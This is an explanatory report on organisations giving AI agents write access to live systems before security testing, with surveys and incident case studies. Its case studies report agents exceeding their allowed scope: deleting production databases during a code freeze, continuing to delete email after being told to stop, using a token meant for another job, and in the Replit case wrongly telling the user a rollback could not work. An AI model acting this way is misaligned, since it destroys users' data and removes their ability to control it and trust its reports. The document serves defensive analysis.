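# Giving AI agents write access to live systems before security testing

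## What write access to a live system means

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses which tools to call and acts on what they return. The tools may be a command line, a database connection, a browser or an email account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies, distinguishes agents, which connect to other software and can act without a person stepping in, from generative AI, which makes text or images for people to use. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each make up a few percent at most.

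Many of these jobs need write access, which is the ability to create, change, send or delete something rather than just read it. The risk here arises when an organisation gives an agent write access to systems its business depends on before anyone has tested what harm the agent could do with it.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer at a small company tells an agent that the nightly invoice job failed and asks it to find out why and fix it. The agent then runs a cycle that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents run some version of the same cycle.

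The program around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the machine and folder the agent is working in, and the developer's sentence. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is a single action outside the model. Here the first request is likely to be a shell command that prints the job's log. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. If the log shows duplicate rows in a billing table, the model may request a database query that lists them and then, once the list is in the prompt, another that deletes them. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. By then, as Bolin notes, a single instruction can have led to hundreds of calls, and the closing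 message is only part of the agent's output, which also includes whatever the calls changed.

A model outputs only text, which can't delete database rows by itself. When the model writes a query that deletes rows, the harness carries out the call, and either the harness or the tool it invokes presents a password or access token that the database accepts. That check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the query.

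An agent can get credentials in two ways. Someone may configure a tool with its own token, or the agent may run under the developer's account. In the second case, the agent's shell commands can open anything that account can, including files where people have left other tokens. Safeguards may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can touch, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, according to Bolin. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

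### Live systems, and what can be undone

A live system, or production, is one that real users or a business depend on, such as the billing database, the cloud account that hosts the website, or the customer records. A staging environment is a copy of the live system for trying changes out. A developer who wipes the staging database loses an afternoon of work, provided that staging is separate from production in fact and not only in name. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

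*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off the prompts that ask a person to approve each of a coding agent's commands, because the prompts slowed them down. Their development environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a table and everything in it, against production. The company lost nothing, because both were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild. But the same command would have deleted a table of customers, and no control in the setup distinguished a customer table from a scratch table. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a firm that develops security technology for coding agents, and the records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account.

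Whether a write is reversible depends on the situation as much as on the command. A write is reversible if someone can undo it with acceptable effort, as with an edit to a file under version control or a changed setting whose old value is on record. Deleting the only backup and sending an email are both irreversible. Backups make many deletions reversible, but only if the backups survive the mistake. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a snapshot under the same identity as the primary data may disappear along with it.

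Reading data doesn't change it, but can still cause harm. Jarmak observes that anything an agent can read may also leak through its output. An agent that summarises medical records can reveal their contents without write access to the database.

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about one in 125, appeared irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each call in isolation, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action took effect in the real world or was part of a simulation. Irreversible calls are also presumably concentrated in certain kinds of agents. An agent that edits code may make thousands of calls without an irreversible one, while an agent that answers customers makes one with every reply, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

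### Authority and reach

When the developer asks the agent to fix the invoice job, she gives it part of her own authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines such a grant as a delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Permission to do one thing does not include permission to do another, so an agent with access to a document does not necessarily have authority to send it to anyone.

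The agent's reach is everything it could change with the credentials it holds or can find, whether or not anyone intended it to. Salomon and colleagues use a closely related term, "effective authority", for what an agent can cause given its tools, credentials, network connections and enforced controls. A block that works reliably removes an action from the agent's effective authority, but a prompt asking the agent to leave production alone does not.

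An agent's access can extend far beyond what its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a developer who connects an agent to GitHub, the code-hosting service, using an older type of access token that carries broad rights over repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access, even if the task concerns only one file in one repository.

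Some of an agent's reach is also indirect. Jarmak describes an agent that cannot delete a backup itself but might take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that sets permissions, retrieve a stored administrator token, or ask a helper service with wider permissions to delete it. None of these routes would appear in a list of the tools in the agent's prompt. Salomon and colleagues concede that effective authority is hard to enumerate when agents discover credentials or pass work to other agents while running. In practice, any statement of an agent's reach is an estimate, and it is more likely to be too small than too large.

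Reach matters because the model chooses its actions during the task. Clear instructions and a better model make a bad choice less likely, but they don't reduce the damage that the worst available choice would do. If the token for the invoice job also gives write access to the backups, the job could destroy them, however unlikely that is, until someone changes the token. Reach limits how much damage an agent can do but doesn't determine how often it does any, so an agent with enormous reach may run for years without incident.

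Agents need enough access to be useful, and how much they need can change from one task to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that a token restricted to reading one repository is no longer enough when the next task is to repair a failing build. These changes make it harder to follow the security rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its task needs.

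### Four hard cases

Under the definitions above, an agent assigned to staging has write access to production if a production token sits somewhere the agent can look, even before it finds the token. The assignment describes what the agent was granted and doesn't limit what it can reach. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports such a case at the software company PocketOS, where an agent working in staging used a token from an unrelated location to delete a storage volume. "Can find" covers a password in a file that the agent's account can open, but not one in a locked safe.

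A read-only agent does not gain write access when a person carries out its advice, because the person holds the credential and can decline. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a cyber-defence agent that can revoke credentials or change firewall rules and a system that only recommends such steps. However, the distinction depends on the person's attention. The same paper describes attacks that lead someone to approve an action without scrutiny because the agent has framed it as urgent. A developer who pastes every suggested command into a terminal without reading it has in effect given the agent her own write access.

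Whether a coding agent has write access to a live system depends on what happens to its changes after it submits them. If the agent can write only to a code repository, but a pipeline with wider permissions automatically merges and deploys any change that passes the tests, then the agent has write access to production with a delay of some minutes. Letting the agent edit the tests as well increases the risk, because they are the only check between it and the live system. If a person must approve each merge, the agent can only propose changes, as long as it cannot alter the rule that requires approval.

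An agent that can only send email still has write access, even though it looks like the mildest of the four. A sent email can't be undone, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The possible harm depends mostly on what else the agent can read and whom it can write to. An agent that can read a list of customers' debts and email any address can cause a serious breach. Some organisations also run agents that monitor incoming mail, so one agent's message can become part of another agent's prompt.

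### What may be untested

Security testing means trying to find out, before launch, whether an agent in its actual setting can cause harm by accident or under attack. People use "untested" loosely to mean that nobody has tested the model, that nobody has tested the integration (the agent together with its prompt, tools, credentials, data sources and the systems it acts on), or that one of them has changed since both were tested.

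The safety tests that a model's developer publishes cannot cover a company's integration of that model, because the developer does not have the company's tokens, database or deployment pipeline. A company may overlook this when the published tests are extensive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the parts outside the model that can cause an incident, including the system prompt (the standing instructions), the scaffolding, the tools and the information the agent draws on. For example, a coding agent may fail to correct a bug because its scaffolding did not pass along all the error messages, or an agent may have far more access to a user's machine than its task requires. These faults arise only once someone assembles the system. Salomon and colleagues argue that components can combine dangerously even when each one behaves exactly as its documentation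 describes.

The developer also cannot easily find out afterwards what an agent did. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session of agent activity, and that it cannot determine whether the financial trades Claude orders go through.

A model that more often ignores hostile instructions in the material it reads during tests should be safer in most settings, but how much safer depends on the setting. Jarmak reports that Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 328 workspace tasks with planted risks and ran them on 20 combinations of model and harness, for 6,560 trials in all. Safety varied with the combination and with how the risk reached the agent.

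A passed test applies only to the configuration tested, and Jarmak recommends testing permissions again after any change to a role, scope, delegation path or tool. The model can change even if the customer changes nothing. Ezell and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering; OpenAI said afterwards that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have combined to cause it. Bolin mentions that outside servers can also alter the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. Permissions also expand through ordinary use because, as Wang and colleagues observe, each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do and nothing narrows it again.

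Checking that an agent does its job well does not replace security testing. A functional test of the invoice agent would check whether the invoices now go out. A security test would examine what else the agent could have deleted with the same token, and whether a line of text in a customer's order could have led it to do so. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, signs of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance appeared in 68.0% of runs, and 66.22% of runs were both unsafe and complete. About 97% of the unsafe runs therefore finished the task, and a team that measured only task completion would have recorded those runs as successes. The researchers had planted the risks, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use.

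## Why organisations connect agents first and test later

A team can know all of this and still decide to connect the agent first. Some teams do it without much thought, but there is also a serious argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is worth much more when it acts than when it only advises.
2. No test reproduces the live system, so testing removes only part of the risk.
3. The damage an untested agent is likely to do is small, and someone can undo it.
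4. Real use exposes faults sooner than testing does.
5. Delay therefore costs more than the damage it would prevent.

An organisation that accepts all five premises should connect the agent now and fix what breaks. The premises also support one another. If tests miss most faults, for example, waiting for them adds little safety, so even a small loss from the delay outweighs the benefit.

### Acting and advising

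An agent that only advises still needs a person to act, and organisations usually adopt agents to save that person's time. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 66 practitioners who said why they had built an agent, 80% cited higher productivity and 72% cited fewer hours of human work, but only 12% cited reducing risk.

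Some of the gains are real and large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been added to the main codebase) per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the period. The study's main estimate of the gain, which compares each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times.

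Even that number is uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt the tools. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also describe the company, which paid for AI tools without limits, as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

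AI coding tools can increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on over 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than developers without AI.

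Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI work is a poor replacement for the human work around it. A textbook production function shows how severe that limit is. Let A be AI work and H human work, each starting at 1 and carrying equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration:

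output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Increasing AI work (A) by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, raises output by about 24% if human work (H) stays at 1. Unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. A manager who accepts this result has a reason to remove people from the remaining steps, and giving the agent write access is one way to do that.

One objection to deploying first is that many agents are useful without write access. One team told Pan and colleagues that its agent writes bug reports for engineers and can't modify production. At another, engineers carry out the steps that the agent recommends. Interviewees also said that agents taking minutes to respond still outperformed people by a factor of ten. A defender of deploying first can reply that advice piles up waiting for someone to act on it. There is evidence for this at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of pull requests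 per reviewer roughly doubled.

Clearing a backlog may not be worth much. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The premise is most convincing where there is a backlog of routine work and somebody is waiting for the results.

### What a test can reproduce

Agents are hard to test. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). Instead, they relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live agent, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results.

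The teams had practical reasons for testing later. Regulated industries have little public data, so experts have to build the test sets, and collecting and labelling the data can take months. One vendor's customers each had their own tools and local forms of dialogue, so a standard benchmark wasn't feasible. Mistakes by an AI agent in insurance may only show up later, as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

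However, these obstacles mostly make it hard to judge whether an agent's work is good. A security test can often be simpler. Testers don't need a labelled set of insurance decisions to find out whether the agent's token can delete the claims database. A list of the token's permissions and a copy of the database would be enough, and replaying a known incident in such a copy can take little work.

A security test that finds only half of an agent's dangerous permissions is still useful, because someone can remove that half before launch. The best reply from defenders of deploying first is that the dangerous permissions are the ones nobody knew about. A tidy copy of PocketOS's system, for example, might not have contained the stray token that its agent found. This is a fair point, and a clean result on a limited sample of tests is weak evidence about rare failures. But it justifies deploying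 first only if tests catch so little that running them isn't worth the wait.

### How bad the damage is likely to be

Most mistakes that agents make seem to be minor. The dropped scratch tables cost their company nothing, and few of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, even as AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 65% of surveyed enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Of those, 29% reported measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, so most apparently had none.

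These figures describe the typical mistake, but the expected damage may depend mainly on the rare bad one. Measurable harm at about 19% of enterprises (29% of 65%) is not obviously small. Revert counts also miss incidents and some defects, as He and colleagues caution, and reverting a code change doesn't restore database rows that the change deleted. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data, and a leak of that data can't be undone.

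Organisations can argue that they deliberately keep the stakes low. About half of the agents in that survey served the organisation's own employees, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that their agents had write access, but that changes had to pass rule-based checks in a sandbox before reaching production.

Those precautions may well help, but an organisation that has taken them has already asked what the agent can reach and what would happen if it misbehaved. Establishing that damage will be small and reversible requires checking the agent's reach and the backups, which is a good part of the security test that the argument proposes to postpone. Organisations can easily skip this check because a string of harmless mistakes seems to confirm that any damage will be small.

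### Learning from real use

Real users do things that testers don't think of. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often built their tests by starting with a set of questions and correct answers, then having experts extend it using interactions collected from users of the agent. People also get better with practice. In a study by He and colleagues, the estimated gain from adopting AI tools grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine.

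Using an agent exposes a fault only if somebody notices it, though. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, says that 58% of respondents took five hours or longer to detect and respond to incidents involving agents. A faulty agent can do a lot in that time, and an attacker who has taken control of an agent has a strong reason to stay unnoticed.

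Coding agents' mistakes are easier to catch than those of most other agents, because compilers and test suites quickly detect broken code. Real use is usually a good way to find frequent, visible faults, such as a wrong total on an invoice, but not a permission that nobody has misused yet.

### What delay costs

The final premise is a comparison, so it helps to write it down. Let B be the extra weekly value of an agent that acts over one that only advises, T the number of weeks that testing takes and C the cost of the testing itself. Let L be the loss from a serious failure and p the probability that testing would have prevented it. Deploying first pays if

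BT + C > pL.

As an invented example, if the agent would bring in an extra $10,000 a week, testing would take four weeks and cost $20,000, and the worst plausible failure would cost $3 million, the left side of the inequality is $60,000. Deploying first then pays only if testing has less than a 2% chance of preventing the failure. L depends on the agent's reach, so the same four-week delay can be worthwhile for one agent but not for another.

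B is hard to estimate for real organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. A large firm that holds back can therefore see its rivals scaling agents.

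It's less clear what the rivals are gaining. 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. Costs are also rising. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

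A defender may be right that profits lag behind adoption, as they did with earlier computing investments, and that waiting for proof means arriving late, but an organisation can keep using an agent during a security test. Staff can work with it in staging or with read-only access, and presumably much of the skill they build up there carries over. Until the test ends, the organisation only goes without the agent's ability to make changes in live systems.

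The most successful adopters also appear to think risk management is worth the time. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and with significant value were much more likely than others to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions. This is only a correlation, and richer or more ambitious firms may do more of everything.

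L should also include losses to customers whose records an agent deletes or leaks, but the manager who decides on the launch date may count only the company's losses. Deploying first can then look cheap to the manager even when the total cost is high.

On balance, the argument works for an agent with a small, known reach and backups it cannot touch. If nobody has examined the agent's reach, the argument depends on an unchecked assumption that L is small.

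### Targets, borrowed accounts and defaults

Organisations can also end up deploying first without anyone having made this calculation.

One cause is pressure to use AI. He et al. cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. When a target counts merged pull requests, time spent examining an agent's permissions does not count towards it. At the company with the doubling target, monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

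The target may not explain all of this. Output barely changed when the technology chief announced the target and rose when individual developers took up the tools, although the announcement prompted much of that uptake. Review can also be thin in open-source projects, where there is usually no boss to set a target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

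Another cause is that reusing an existing account is easier than creating one for an agent. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organisations ran agents under shared service accounts, which several programs or teams use, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, with some doing both. Such accounts may still carry permissions granted years ago for another purpose. Of the respondents, 43% estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering, and Baron suggests that shared accounts and long-lived credentials may become practical shortcuts.

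Vendors' products can encourage the same habits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with developers. Consumer products more often had built-in limits on what their tools could do. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce's Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered safeguards as optional modules. HubSpot's platform requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that platform providers cannot anticipate every setting where customers will use an agent, and that customers cannot inspect the model. Providers and customers may therefore each reasonably expect the other to do the testing.

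Finally, it's often unclear whose job the testing would be. When Baron asked who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can access, 28% of respondents named the security team, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the team that manages identities. Another 9% said there was no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 15% of respondents to the same survey weren't sure who would be responsible after an agent had done something unwanted.

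Even engineers who own an agent may not put its security first. Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that they prioritise quality and correctness over security, and 38% ranked core technical performance as their top priority, compared with 3% for governance. This is understandable, since an agent that gives wrong answers fails on its first day, while excessive permissions may cause no problems for months.

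### How often agents go live untested

The most quoted survey figures don't explain why organisations connect agents before testing them, although people often use them that way. The closest is probably a figure from a Gravitee report, which Shadow AI Watch, a secondary source, describes as showing that 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. The rest include agents with partial approval. IT Brief UK notes that the research was carried out for Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and APIs.

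Secondary sources differ on who answered Gravitee's questions. Shadow AI Watch says the executive-level data came from a separate survey of 750 technology executives in the United States and Britain, while Claw Times gives a total of 919 executives and practitioners. The difference matters because an engineer who launched an agent knows what happened before launch, while an executive may be guessing. Approval is also separate from testing, since a security department can sign off on an agent after reading a form, and a careful engineering team can test one thoroughly without asking permission.

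Baron's figures come from an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The most relevant question asked whether respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need for their tasks. The headline figure of 74% combines the 21% who agreed strongly with the 53% who agreed somewhat. The question didn't ask respondents to compare an agent's permissions with its task, so they could agree without having checked.

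Another headline finding from the same survey is that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's. That figure includes everyone who didn't say they could do so "very clearly". However, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever initiated them.

The earlier survey by the same body had 445 respondents, who answered in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, paid for it and again helped to write the questions. In the published summary, 53% of organisations report that agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% of respondents said that this never happened. In the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), Zenity's chief executive calls violations routine at nine in ten organisations.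 The survey can yield 53% or about 90%, depending on which answers one adds up, and violations that respondents reported as occasional can end up described as routine.

The sponsor helped choose the survey questions, and a company that sells a remedy has an interest in questions that make the problem look widespread. The answers may still be accurate, and the Cloud Security Alliance says its own analysts analysed and interpreted the data. The Alliance's analysts worked under the same arrangement with Token, another security vendor, on a survey of 418 people.

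Even if the sponsors were neutral, it would be hard to work out from these surveys what share of agents are deployed untested. Each respondent answers for a whole organisation, whether it runs one agent or a thousand, so the percentages count organisations or opinions rather than agents. The respondents are also not known to be a random sample. And they can't report agents they don't know about, although 54% of organisations in the Zenity survey reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents.

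Survey results also depend on how an incident is defined. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Gravitee's figure, reported by CIO Dive (2026), is 88%, but it covers both confirmed and suspected security and privacy incidents. Surveys could also understate the problem, because security staff may prefer not to report their own failures, even anonymously.

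Other vendor surveys suggest nearly the opposite. In *Survey* (2026), a study commissioned by Okta, which sells identity software, 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. In the survey that SecureWorld describes, 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment, so at least some reviews evidently happen before launch.

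A reliable estimate of how often agents are deployed untested would start from a random sample of agents in live use. For each one, an auditor would look for a dated record of a security test and check whether it covered the agent's current tools and credentials. Pan and colleagues say they are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up to their interviews. Many organisations describe borrowed accounts and unclear ownership, so it's reasonable to believe that untested deployment is common, but there is no good basis for putting a percentage on it until someone publishes audit results.

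### What developers disclose about their own tests

Customers who haven't tested an agent often can't consult safety test results from its developer either. As of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four products had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's risks and tests) that covered the agent rather than just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests.

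Vendors disclosed the least about the products that businesses connect to their own records. For the 13 enterprise agents, 66% of the index's entries on safety and evaluation were empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Enterprise vendors mostly treated safety as compliance certification and data security. HubSpot, for instance, reported that an outside firm had tested its security by trying to break into its system, but HubSpot didn't publish the methods or results.

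An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, so some of these developers may have tested extensively and not published the results. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, and outsiders know even less about those.

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about safety. The two editions used different rules for choosing agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved. For most agents in the newer edition, customers who want the developer's safety test results will have to ask for them.

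## Damage without an attacker

An untested agent can cause serious damage during ordinary work, even when nobody attacks it. Five well-known incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how. Most of the detail comes from people who lost data or from companies whose products played a part, so the incidents are evidence that these failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Four failure modes

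Accidents with agents take at least four forms. Each has a question that helps to identify it:

| Failure mode | What the agent does | Identifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Takes the right action on the wrong system | Did someone want this action, but on a different system? |
| Unchecked authority | Takes a high-impact action that nothing limits | Did every control outside the model fail to block the action, delay it or make it easy to undo? |
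| Overreach | Leaves the scope of its task | If the action had gone exactly as planned, would it still have been outside the job? |
| Disregarded instruction | Acts against an explicit instruction | Had someone told the agent not to do this, or to wait? |

Suppose the developer with the failed invoice job asks her agent to delete the duplicate rows in staging. If it deletes them from the live billing table instead, it has hit the wrong target. If it upgrades the database server because the version looks old, it has overreached, because she didn't want an upgrade anywhere. If she told it to list the duplicates and wait, but it deletes them at once, it has disregarded an instruction, even though deleting them was the purpose of the job. If a single query can permanently erase the whole table, the agent has unchecked authority.

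One incident can involve several of these failures. Unchecked authority is part of the setup, so a reviewer can find it before launch by examining the token and the backups. Wrong targets, overreach and disregarded instructions only appear once the agent acts, and how much damage they do depends largely on whether its authority was unchecked.

### The right command with the wrong file

The clearest case of a wrong target happened at DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. Alexey Grigorev, who built it, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his newsletter, alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. He managed his cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and removes them according to a written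 description. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" removes everything in that record. The deletion happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing resources and began creating them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command partway through.
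3. He asked Claude to work out which resources were duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he fetched the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude then announced that it would use terraform destroy, because this would be cleaner and simpler than removing the resources another way. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

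The command removed the course platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automated snapshots disappeared as well. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own console. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

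Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but doesn't fully explain the loss, which happened because the old state file was restored in the middle of the clean-up. If that file had stayed on the old computer, terraform destroy would presumably have removed only the duplicates, as Grigorev wanted.

The agent also overreached somewhat, since Grigorev had supplied the old folder only for comparison. Nothing checked the agent's authority or protected the database from deletion, and the AWS request that deleted the database also deleted its snapshots. The only remaining safeguard was Grigorev, who was watching. He could have stopped the command but had no reason to think that its target had changed.

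He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and he now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. The DataTalks.Club incident supports his argument. `terraform destroy` would have been the right command with the other state file, so a filter that looked only at the command could not have distinguished the mistake from correct use.

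### Instructions that did not hold

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and deleted live records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

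A code freeze among colleagues works because people remember it and expect trouble if they break it. Some teams also enforce it by locking the code repository. Lemkin's freeze was only text in a chat, and he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce one. The agent disregarded his instruction, but it could do so much damage only because it had write access to production, which Wang and colleagues blame for the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, which protects production data even if an agent ignores a freeze.

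An instruction can also fail because the model no longer has it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. She wrote in posts quoted by Willison (2026) that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

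Compaction shortens a prompt that has grown too long for the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue said her original instruction was lost during this step. If so, the model still had a job to do on her inbox but no longer had the order to wait.

A screenshot shows the agent searching for old messages and running a command to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

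Accounts of the loss differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue's quoted posts don't give a number or mention whether she recovered the messages, although most mail services let users restore deleted mail from the trash for some time.

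This was a disregarded instruction rather than overreach, because Yue did want to clear out old email once she had approved the suggestions. However, if her explanation is right, the model no longer had her instruction when it acted, so a model that follows instructions more reliably would not have helped. Her later messages may not have reached the model either, since some harnesses hold new messages until the agent finishes its current run, but the screenshot doesn't show whether that happened here.

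Yue wasn't certain of the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but didn't know whether she had missed one. Her weeks of trials were a sensible precaution, but the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so a longer trial on it would probably not have revealed the problem either.

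### A token for another job

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, was the first detailed account of how the company lost its database.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, although sources give conflicting dates. Crane published his post on Saturday 25 April, placed the deletion on the previous afternoon and called 23 April "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) implies that the deletion happened on the day Crane published his post. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) appears under 27 April, when news of the case was spreading.

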